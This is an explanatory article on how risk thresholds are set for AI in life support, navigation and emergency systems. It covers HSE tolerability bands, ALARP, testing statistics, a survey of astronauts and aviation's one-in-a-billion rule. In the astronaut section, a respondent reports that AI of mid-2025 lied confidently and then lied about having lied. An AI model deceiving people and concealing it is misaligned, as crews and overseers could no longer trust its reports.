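# Acceptable risk thresholds for AI failure in life support, navigation and emergency response

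## What an acceptable failure rate is and how one is chosen

An acceptable risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that the responsible authority will allow, per hour, per mission or per use. Aviation regulators, space agencies and the bodies that approve medical equipment all use some form of threshold, though not all of them express it as a number. None of them can require zero risk, because any machine can fail and each further safeguard adds expense, weight or delay.

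Most of the reasoning behind these thresholds was developed for nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft in the second half of the twentieth century. Engineers are now putting learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written instructions, into systems on which lives depend. There is no agreed threshold for AI in general. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that legislatures and international bodies have yet to settle how much AI risk society will accept. They argue that AI in safety-critical and military systems should meet the thresholds that already apply to those systems.

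### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential of a thing to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the harm will reach someone in a specified way. A store of flammable liquid is a hazard for as long as the liquid is there. The risk depends on the tanks, the quantity and how close people work to them, all of which an engineer can change.

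Risk combines the severity of a harm, meaning how bad it would be, with its probability, meaning how likely it is within a stated period. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the example of a spectator who says "risky" as a steeplechaser approaches a high fence. The spectator means that a fall would be nasty, and may not think a fall is likely at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the international guide for safety standards defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people, whereas the general management standard counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

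Engineers often lay severity and probability out in a grid called a risk matrix. The one below is invented.

| How often the harm occurs | Minor injury | Serious injury | One death | Many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reduce | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Once in 10 to 1,000 years | Accept | Reduce | Refuse | Refuse |
| Once in 1,000 to 100,000 years | Accept | Accept | Reduce | Refuse |
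| Less than once in 100,000 years | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

"Refuse" means that the system may not operate, and "reduce" means that it may operate if its owner has done what is practicable to lower the risk. The highest permitted frequency is once in 10 years for a serious injury, once in 1,000 years for a death and once in 100,000 years for many deaths, so each of these steps in severity lowers the limit by a factor of a hundred. Aviation uses the same principle, with four severity classes from minor to catastrophic and a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

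A matrix is coarse, so two failures in the same box can differ a hundredfold in frequency. An applicant can also split one failure into several narrower ones, each rare enough to drop into a lower row, without making the system safer.

### Per hour, per mission, per demand

A failure probability must refer to a stated period or occasion. For equipment that works continuously, such as a ventilator, engineers use the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Spaceflight planners usually want the probability for a whole mission, because the crew accepts the risk of the whole trip at once. For a system that sits idle until an emergency, such as a fire extinguisher in an engine bay, the useful figure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed.

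A constant failure rate converts into a probability over a period by the formula

p = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

In each short interval, the equipment survives with probability 1 − (rate × interval length). The product of these probabilities over the whole period approaches exp(−rate × time) as the intervals get shorter, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−rate × time).

A hypothetical air pump with a failure rate of 0.00002 per hour fails once in 50,000 hours on average. On a ten-hour flight, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. On a 180-day mission, which lasts 4,320 hours, the probability is about 8.3 per cent. Multiplying the rate by the time gives 8.6 per cent, which is slightly too high because the result is the expected number of failures, and a pump that the crew repairs can fail more than once. The difference is negligible for short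 periods.

Thresholds in different units can be compared only after converting them to the same unit. Suppose one authority allows a one-in-a-million chance of loss per hour and another allows a one-in-1,000 chance per mission. Although the hourly figure is a thousand times smaller, the two limits are equal for a 1,000-hour mission. For a two-hour mission, the hourly limit is 500 times stricter, and for a 10,000-hour mission, it permits about ten times as much risk.

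A failure rate per demand has to be combined with how often demands occur. If an automatic cut-off fails once in 1,000 demands, it will leave an emergency unprotected about once in 10,000 years if emergencies occur once a decade, but about once in 19 years if they occur every week. Ordinary statistics have the same problem. HSE points out that air, road and rail travel have to be compared per kilometre or per journey because people use the three so unequally.

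A threshold can also limit either one person's yearly chance of dying, which regulators call individual risk, or the yearly frequency of accidents that kill many people at once, which they call societal risk. To convert between them, an analyst has to know how many people are exposed and for how long.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest source for an acceptable failure rate is the accident record. Starr observed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had balanced the benefits of technology against accidental deaths by trial, error and later correction. An authority that adopts an established industry's accident rate adopts the result of that process. HSE derived the limit for large accidents in its nuclear document this way. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year, and improvements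 to the industrial plants at Canvey Island had cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. From these two cases HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was roughly the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that it should aim for less.

A technology's record shows what risks people have put up with, not necessarily what they would have agreed to, and a new technology has no record. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator wants a single threshold. They recommend adding a margin of safety to any estimate.

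A second approach is to require only that the new system be no worse than what it replaces, whether that is an older machine or a trained person. The failure rate of trained people at the same task is called the human baseline. This approach is appealing because if people already accept the risk of a human dispatcher or pilot, a machine that fails less often leaves them better off, and nobody has to decide what level of risk is right in the abstract.

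Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold, at least for military systems. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ from human failures and are hard to predict, so its risks should be judged like those of other safety-critical technology, whether or not it does a job that people used to do. This is a good reason not to rely on an average alone. Human dispatchers make different mistakes from one another, but copies of one program all make the same mistake on the same day, and an equal error rate can hide that difference. The argument is weaker against using human performance as a minimum standard. Where people do the task now, refusing a machine that would harm fewer people also leads to deaths, and a regulator cannot take those deaths into account without measuring how well people perform.

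#### The British bands

Britain has the most fully explained set of numbers. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988, revised the text in 1992, and in 2001 extended the scheme to all the hazards it regulated. The scheme divides risks into three regions. HSE treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, other than in exceptional cases, and a risk below a lower limit as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two limits is tolerable, which means that people live with it for the sake of a benefit while keeping it under review. HSE distinguishes this from accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it stands.

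The figures are yearly probabilities of death for one person. The upper limit for workers is about 1 in 1,000. HSE based it on the risk that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any British industry. It found that only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, for members of the public, because they do not choose the exposure and are not paid for it. That figure happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower limit, 1 in a million, is close to the risk of electrocution at home, a danger that does not cause people to change how they live.

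These derivations mix measurement with judgement. The worker's limit is supported by statistics, though HSE admits they have gaps. The factor of ten for the public is a round number that seemed right. At a later inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, the inspector Michael Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve it, but did not change the general limit.

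In the middle region the owner must bring the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. The test comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may stop only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The owner reaches that point sooner or later because each further tenfold cut removes less risk. In an example from Open University teaching material, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90 per cent of the original risk. The next tenfold cut can remove only another 9 per cent, and may cost more.

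In practice, ALARP usually determines how far a risk must be reduced, because the upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE also sometimes acts on risks in the broadly acceptable region. Gas incidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is within that region, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks because the national average was a poor guide to their tenants' risk.

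HSE built the scheme from three kinds of criterion that regulators had used separately, and recorded the flaws of each. A fixed risk limit for everyone protects the individual but leads analysts to assume unrealistic worst cases. A rule that always requires the best available technology ignores cost, so furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. A comparison of costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear.

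#### The price of a safeguard

Comparing costs with benefits can also produce a threshold by itself. The authority decides how much it will pay to prevent one death, and requires safeguards until the next safeguard would cost more than that per death prevented. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure it took from road safety policy, and twice as much for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It is not the price of a particular life.

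For example, a hypothetical device costs £5 million and lowers the yearly risk of death for 20,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It prevents one death a year on average, or ten over its ten-year working life, so each prevented death costs £500,000 and the device is worth buying. If it cost £200 million, each prevented death would cost £20 million, and the owner could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE fixed no multiple at which disproportion becomes gross, so the owner has to argue that from the circumstances. The method exposes trade-offs that other methods hide. Its main weakness is that it totals the deaths prevented regardless of who is at risk, so a small group can carry a high risk indefinitely if protecting them is expensive.

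#### What people accept, and what they say

Starr wanted to infer the public's own threshold from its behaviour. He compared the death rates of activities with estimates of their benefits, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit. Other writers went on to cite these conclusions as if they were laws. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10,000, the same figure HSE later chose for the public.

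*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) refitted Starr's own data and did not reproduce his laws. Risk rose as the benefit to the power 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had been based on four points, one of which had no measured benefit. Starr also cited the higher pay of miners in more dangerous jobs, but when Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic wage that any worker receives, the cubic relation between risk and pay became linear. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that Starr's method was too sensitive to its assumptions to yield a formula, which is hard to dispute when one curve was based on four points. They did not deny that people accept more risk when they choose it or gain from it.

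The alternative is to ask people what level of risk they would accept. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judge 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey with 75 American adults. Participants said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it would have to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost. The researchers then divided each item's perceived risk by the answer to get its acceptable level. Motor vehicles scored 50 for perceived risk, and one group said they needed to be 7.9 times safer, which put their acceptable level at 6.3.

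In the repeat survey, people thought surgery should be about three times safer and commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier than it was. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, and participants judged that level about right. About 26 per cent of judgements were that something should be safer, down from 50 per cent in 1978. In 1978 people had a weak tendency to tolerate more risk from things they found more beneficial (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31), but this tendency disappeared in the repeat survey.

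The surveys have two weaknesses as a source of thresholds. The answers are on a relative scale, in which the least risky item scores ten, so they can't be converted into a probability per hour. They also changed between surveys, perhaps because the second group was more diverse or because some of the 30 items had become safer by 2013. In both surveys, however, most of how people ranked risks was explained by how much dread a danger inspires and how unfamiliar or poorly understood it is, neither of which is captured by a threshold that counts only deaths.

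Each of these methods needs someone's judgement to produce a number, and it matters whose judgement that is. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. HSE likewise left the final decision to the people who bear the risk, with experts advising them.

### Random failure and design error

A threshold in failures per hour best suits random hardware failures, such as worn bearings, cracked seals and memory bits flipped by cosmic rays. These failures happen to individual parts at unpredictable moments, and an engineer can measure their rate by running many parts and counting the failures. Duplication helps against them. If each of two independent pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, both fail on about one flight in a million.

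A design error, by contrast, is present from the first day in every copy of the system, but causes no failure until some input triggers it. If a controller's programmer forgot that temperatures can fall below zero, the controller could run for twenty years in a warm country without failing. If it were then moved to a cold country, it would fail on the first freezing morning, and an identical backup would fail at the same moment. Any failure rate for the controller therefore depends as much on the weather as on the controller itself.

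HSE faced a similar problem with nuclear plants, where it could not calculate the risk from some causes of accidents, including human error. It first estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from plant failure at about 1 in a million a year, then widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for the factors it could not quantify. The wider range was based on judgement, rather than measurement, of how well people had designed and managed the plant.

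Errors of learned components resemble design errors. Training fixes the component's behaviour, so certain inputs, such as a runway in low sun or a caller with an accent that was rare in the training data, lead to wrong outputs in every copy. Some components add a random element to their output, but training also fixes how likely they are to go wrong on a given input. Retraining may remove some of these faults and introduce others. Unlike a programmer's forgotten minus sign, the fault is not in a line of code that a reviewer could find, and the developers cannot list the inputs that trigger it. But they can run the component on a large sample of inputs and count the errors, which gives a rate, such as one error in 1,000 images.

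That figure is a fair prediction only if the inputs in service resemble the sample, and it does not convert neatly into failures per hour. A camera system that examines ten images a second and makes one error in 1,000 would average 36 errors an hour, but the errors are seldom independent. Successive images of the same runway in the same fog are nearly identical, so the system may run for months without an error and then be wrong for a full minute during the landing. Averaging over several images makes scattered errors harmless but does not correct a full minute of errors, even if the overall error rate is the same.

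### How much testing a threshold takes

If a system completes n independent trials without failure, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure probability is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is larger. The rule also applies to hours of operation when the failure rate is constant.

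To show that it meets a threshold of one failure in 1,000 demands, an emergency system needs 3,000 successful demands in a row, which a laboratory can often arrange. A threshold of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without a failure, or 100 units running for about four months. Both calculations assume that test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the system during testing. Each assumption raises its own difficulties for learned components.

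Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours, so the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single machine. A thousand machines flying day and night would need about 342 years, and the count would start again after every failure or software change.

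## What astronauts say they would accept from AI

Most surveys of acceptable risk have questioned the general public. Anderson (2026) instead questioned people who train for spaceflight and may one day depend on AI during a mission. Anderson's doctoral dissertation in systems engineering at Colorado State University, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, examines how much AI should do on long missions. A radio message to Mars and its reply can take up to 40 minutes, so a crew in trouble there could not wait for advice from Earth.

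### The survey and its four scenarios

Anderson sent a web questionnaire to 123 people, 73 in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts. Analog astronauts live and work in sealed habitats on Earth that imitate a spacecraft or a base on another planet, so that researchers can study isolation, workload and delayed communication. In NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, for example, a crew spends 45 days on a simulated Mars mission.

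Between 11 June and 29 July 2025, 27 people began the survey and 25 finished it. Of the 27, 17 had been analog astronauts and 8 had flown in space. Most respondents had therefore practised living as a crew in simulated missions on Earth, where they could have walked outside if the air supply had failed.

The survey centred on four scenarios. In the first, AI helps run life support by setting temperature, pressure and humidity and rationing food and water. The second covers routine checks of propellant, trajectory and equipment. In the third, the main scrubber, which removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air, has failed. Its backup is working, and AI could help diagnose and repair the fault. In the fourth, a micrometeorite has punctured the hull and air is escaping. Anderson describes the scenarios as rising in severity, though the routine checks in the second are less severe than life support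 in the first.

No respondent preferred a fully autonomous AI. For decisions in general, 16 of the 27 chose a collaborative role for AI and 14 chose a human-driven process with AI as a tool, so at least three must have chosen both. In the scenarios, the most popular role was "assistant", in which the AI carries out commands under supervision. Nearly everyone wanted a person to be able to override the AI at any time.

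Respondents demanded more reliability in the later scenarios. The share who wanted the AI to be at least 99 per cent error-free peaked at 92 per cent (23 of 25), and the share who wanted fully explainable decisions peaked at 84 per cent (21 of 25). Most respondents trusted AI "somewhat" in high-stakes settings, and most were uncomfortable with it making critical decisions alone. All respondents wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with.

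Respondents also said how much risk of an AI failure they would accept in different parts of a mission. For life support, navigation and emergency response, the most common answer was "minimal". More respondents would accept "moderate" or "severe" risk in scientific experiments.

Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, from the formula

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

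Here n is the 25 people who finished, N is the 123 invited, and p is the share who gave a given answer. Anderson set p at one half, which makes the margin as large as possible. The second square root lowers the margin from 19.6 points because the sample is a fifth of the group. Unanimous answers need a different calculation. If 11 of the 123 wanted full autonomy, a random draw of 27 people would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time, so the two offices may well contain a small minority who want it.

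The 27 volunteered, however, and the formula does not correct for self-selection. Anderson acknowledges that people who were particularly interested in AI, or who had spare time in their training schedules, may have been more likely to take part.

Respondents also gave up nothing by asking for more, a common weakness of stated preferences. Anderson calls the scenarios discrete choice tasks, which usually ask people to choose between packages, such as a highly reliable AI that cannot explain itself and a slightly less reliable one that can. Such choices show how much of one quality people would give up for another, but Anderson's results cover each quality separately. A respondent could ask for near-perfect reliability, full explanations and a permanent override all at once, so it would have been surprising if many had asked for less.

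### "Minimal", "moderate" and "severe"

The risk questions come closest to establishing a threshold, but an engineer could not derive one from the answers because the three labels are grades of the risk a person would accept and have no probabilities attached.

NASA treats likelihood, consequence and acceptance as separate matters. *Updates to the NASA human system risk management process for space exploration* (Antonsen, Connell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 dangers to astronauts' health and performance. The board gives each danger one score for likelihood and another for consequence. It scores each type of mission separately, because an illness that is manageable a day's journey from Earth may be fatal on the way to Mars, where nobody can evacuate the patient. The board also decides whether to accept the risk, accept it with monitoring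 or require more protection. If there is too little evidence to give a danger both scores, the board records it as a "concern" instead of a "risk". An earlier NASA matrix defined "low" likelihood as below 0.1 per cent and "high" as above 1 per cent.

Engineers also tend to use "severe" for the harm itself. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* gives an injury scale for launch and re-entry safety from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal), and two of the survey's three words mean something quite different on that scale.

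| Word | In Anderson's survey | On the injury scale |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The respondent accepts very little risk | Not used; the mildest injury is "minor", meaning superficial |
| Moderate | The respondent accepts some risk | A reversible injury that needs medical attention |
| Severe | The respondent accepts a large risk | A life-threatening injury |

A respondent who accepted "severe" risk in experiments may have meant that the AI could fail often, since a spoiled sample harms nobody. Or they may have meant that a failure could ruin the whole experiment, as long as it was rare. "Minimal" is just as ambiguous, since one astronaut may have had 1 in 100 in mind and another 1 in a million.

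The order of the answers is more informative than the labels, because the same people used the same set of labels for every system. They would accept less risk of an AI failure in life support than in an experiment, as a risk matrix would predict, and they might well have ranked any other automatic equipment the same way. Anderson concludes that agencies could try more advanced AI in experiments first and keep it under tight supervision where lives depend on it. The answers support that order, but they don't establish how reliable the AI must be before it moves from experiments to systems that keep people alive.

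### What 99 per cent would permit

The reliability question did include a number. An AI that takes 100 actions a day on a 210-day voyage, roughly a one-way trip to Mars, would take 21,000 actions. If it were 99 per cent error-free, it would make about 210 errors, or one a day. If the errors were independent, only 37 per cent of days would pass without one. It is hard to believe that 23 of 25 people training for spaceflight would be content with that error rate in an emergency.

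The total depends on what has to be free of errors, as the table shows for the same voyage.

| What is error-free 99 per cent of the time | Number in 210 days | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reading taken every second | 18,144,000 | About 181,000 wrong readings |
| An action, at 100 a day | 21,000 | 210 wrong actions |
| An hour of operation | 5,040 | About 50 hours with an error |
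| A day of operation | 210 | About 2 days with an error |
| The whole voyage | 1 | A 1 in 100 chance of any error at all |

The last row is far stricter than the others. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing 21,000 actions without error, the AI's error probability could be no higher than about 1 in 2.1 million per action.

Errors also differ in their consequences. Setting the cabin half a degree too warm and closing the wrong valve each count as one error, as does a mistake the crew immediately notices and undoes.

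For rare emergencies, the percentage of correct outputs can be a worthless measure. A leak detector that checked the hull once a minute would make 302,400 checks in 210 days. If it missed the only puncture for the ten minutes that mattered, it would still be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A detector that caught every leak but raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks would also be 99 per cent error-free, yet it would disturb the crew about 14 times a day. A usable requirement would state the probability of failure on demand for real leaks and, separately, how many false alarms the crew can tolerate.

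The "99%+" category has no upper limit, so it groups people who would accept 99 per cent with people who want one failure in a billion. The written comments suggest some respondents wanted much more than 99 per cent. One thought the biggest remaining gap was getting the error rate close to zero. Another had answered as an engineer, comparing AI with the reliability required of typical flight hardware and software. The 92 per cent figure shows that respondents wanted very reliable AI, but it is a poor basis for setting a limit of 1 error in 100.

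### Track record or time to intervene

Twenty people added written comments, and two of the comments imply different thresholds. One respondent noted that the decisions of the best-performing systems cannot always be explained, and would be more comfortable with an AI that had been shown to outperform humans, even without an explanation for every decision. This would set the threshold at human performance. The other respondent's answers depended on the worst outcome a wrong action could cause and whether it would happen too fast for a person to reasonably prevent it. This respondent would tolerate more failures when the crew has time to catch the mistake, whether in docking, life support or anything else.

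The first respondent would accept an AI based on its record. The second would make the permitted failure rate depend on whether someone is watching, understands what the AI is doing and can act in time. That person needs at least some explanation, which the first respondent was partly willing to give up. In the scrubber scenario, the working backup gives the crew time to check the AI's diagnosis, so the second approach would allow a fairly fallible AI. In the hull scenario, the AI would have to be very reliable, because an override is of little use if the air runs out before the crew has worked out what went wrong.

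Several respondents thought a full explanation could wait. One wrote that speed is often essential in an emergency, but that the crew should understand afterwards how it was resolved. Another found a scale from "explainable" to "opaque" too crude, and proposed that the AI keep a brief log during time-critical decisions and analyse it in detail later. Delaying the explanation would spare the crew from reading it while the cabin loses air, but would not help them spot a wrong decision while they could still reverse it. Delayed explanation therefore suits the first approach better than the second.

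One respondent wanted spaceflight AI "frozen", so that the version on board stayed identical to the one on the ground and people could run checks and simulations on the same system. In the design chapter, Anderson instead assumes an AI that keeps learning during the mission and periodically checks itself. The respondent has the stronger case where a numerical threshold applies, because each change to the AI weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

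Some of the distrust concerned the AI of mid-2025. One respondent complained that it lied confidently and then lied about having lied, and wrote that NASA would take a human crewmate off the flight for behaving like that. Newer systems may deserve a different judgement, and another respondent expected to adjust their trust with time and experience. The wish for an override may last longer, because one person justified it partly by the unforeseeable situations that the first crews to Mars might face, and better models would not eliminate those.

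### Pilots and experienced crews

Aviation professionals were more willing to let an AI act first, at least in one situation. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a January 2024 survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) of 231 people who worked in aviation, not all of them pilots. One of the survey's eight hypothetical cases was an AI that monitors the approach to a runway. If the risk of a missed approach becomes too high, the AI sounds a warning and starts a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The pilot can override the AI.

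Of the 188 people who answered the question about acceptance, 50 per cent would accept this, 34 per cent would not and 16 per cent had no opinion. Anderson's respondents mostly wanted an AI that waits for commands. The difference may be due to the task as much as the people. A go-around is a standard manoeuvre that usually takes the aircraft away from danger, whereas a wrong action on a leaking spacecraft could use up the time the crew has left.

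In the same case, 59 per cent had at least a little trust that the AI would be as safe as manual flying, but fewer would accept it. Equal safety therefore seems not to be enough for everyone. Those who refused asked most often for human oversight, and many asked who would be accountable. Both concerns are reasons not to treat matching human safety as a sufficient threshold.

The lowest comfort score in the EASA survey, 3.6 out of 7, was for an AI that takes over an air traffic controller's role. Respondents were convinced that controllers who no longer practised the job would be unable to recover the situation manually if the AI failed. A spacecraft crew could lose its skills in the same way during months of automated flight, and the override that nearly all of Anderson's respondents wanted would then protect the crew less.

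How well crews perform with an AI is separate from what they say about it. Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University studied Daphne, a virtual assistant that helps astronauts diagnose spacecraft faults, in a laboratory and in a simulated NASA mission. In an interview with TWiT (2025), a podcast network, he described large benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews. An AI that improves on beginners may add little for trained astronauts, so a human baseline for spaceflight has to come from people trained like a real crew.

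## Airliner systems: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators attach a probability to each severity label, which Anderson's survey of astronauts did not do. For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in section 25.1309 of its regulations, and EASA in the European rule with the same number, CS 25.1309. Both rules limit failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft and the people in it that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, such as the loss of all pitch control.

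The rules state the main limits in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure, a hazardous one must be "extremely remote", and a major one must be "remote". Guidance for manufacturers gives the corresponding probabilities. The current US guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), and the European guidance is AMC 25.1309, which EASA revised in 2020 in *CS-25 Amendment 24*. The two use the same severity classes and nearly the same figures.

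| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the pilots | Effect on passengers and others | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of functions or safety margin | Slightly more work | Discomfort | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significant loss of functions or safety margin | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
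| Hazardous | Large loss of functions or safety margin | Too much work or distress to perform reliably | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Two or more deaths | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

If 1,000 aircraft each flew 60,000 hours before retiring, the fleet would fly 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 600 times, a hazardous one six times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times. The catastrophic figure fits the FAA's qualitative definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

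Data on component failures are seldom precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and up to twice the limit for major ones. It is stricter about averaging risk over a flight. For example, a failure that matters only during landing might have a probability of 4 in a billion per landing, on flights that last eight hours. Averaged over the whole flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would pass. The FAA tells manufacturers to divide by one hour instead, which gives 4 in a billion per hour, so the design fails.

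Some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, has no numerical limit on its probability of failure. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating that probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Where the billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators wanted to keep aircraft from becoming more dangerous as the number of safety-critical systems grew, and they started from the accident record. The table sets out their reasoning as the FAA and EASA describe it.

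| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Accident record |
| Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Rough estimate from the record |
| Systems in a new aircraft should cause no more than that | Limit of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together | Policy choice |
| An aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
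| Each condition gets an equal share | Limit of 10⁻⁹ for each | Convention |

Only the first two steps are based on observation. The International Federation of Airworthiness compares the starting figure, one fatal accident in a million hours, with a human life. A hundred years is roughly 876,000 hours, so this rate is about one fatal accident in a very long lifetime spent in the air.

Regulators took the last two steps for convenience. Concorde's standard limited the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions to 10⁻⁷ and gave no figure for each. To check that total, engineers had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" according to EASA's guidance, that there were no more than 100 such conditions, and gave each a hundredth of the total. The FAA adopted the scheme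 in its first circular on the subject, in 1982.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer one about once in 10 million hours. With 500 conditions, it would suffer one about once in 2 million hours, although every condition still complied. In practice many conditions fall far below the limit, so the total probability may be much smaller. In exceptional cases, when 10⁻⁹ is technically or economically impracticable for some condition, EASA lets the manufacturer return to the original total by using well-proven construction methods and showing that all catastrophic conditions caused by systems add up to about 10⁻⁷ or less.

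Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, so the same reasoning would give a stricter limit today. If serious accidents now happened once in 10 million hours and the other steps stayed the same, the limit for each condition would be 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The FAA has kept the old value because aircraft designed under the whole scheme have had an acceptable record in service. That record supports the scheme as a whole, but it does not show that 10⁻⁹ is the right number, because the scheme contains several other safeguards. The FAA adds that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

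### No single failure may be catastrophic

The most important of those safeguards requires engineers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to design the aircraft to survive that failure. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude they would not occur. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for that exception.

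A "single failure" in this rule also includes any group of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. The FAA's examples of common causes of such failures include a sensor that supplies several systems, the loss of a power supply, a localised fire, leaking fluid and a maintenance error. A mistake in the written requirements can also be a common cause, because two separate computers built to those requirements will both repeat it.

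A fault tree starts with a failure condition and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. In a hypothetical aircraft, two channels control pitch and either can do the job alone, but both take their data from the same sensor.

```
Loss of all pitch control
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── Channel 1 fails
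    │   └── Channel 2 fails
    └── Shared sensor fails
```

Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the sensor fails once in 10 million hours, and mechanics check everything before a one-hour flight. For events this rare, the probabilities multiply at the AND gate and very nearly add at the OR gate:

P(loss) ≈ (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵) + 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷

The sensor is a hundred times more reliable than either channel, yet it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the risk. The next table compares some design changes.

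| Design | Both channels fail separately | Shared sensor fails | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Channels ten times more reliable | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| A separate sensor for each channel | About 10⁻¹⁰ | None | About 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Separate sensors, channels three times less reliable | About 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | None | About 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Better channels reduce the total by only 0.1 per cent and leave it a hundred times above the limit. Separate sensors bring it under the limit even if the channels are worse than before. A shared sensor that failed only once in 10 billion hours would also bring the total under the limit, but the design would still break the single-failure rule, which protects passengers if the estimate for the sensor is wrong.

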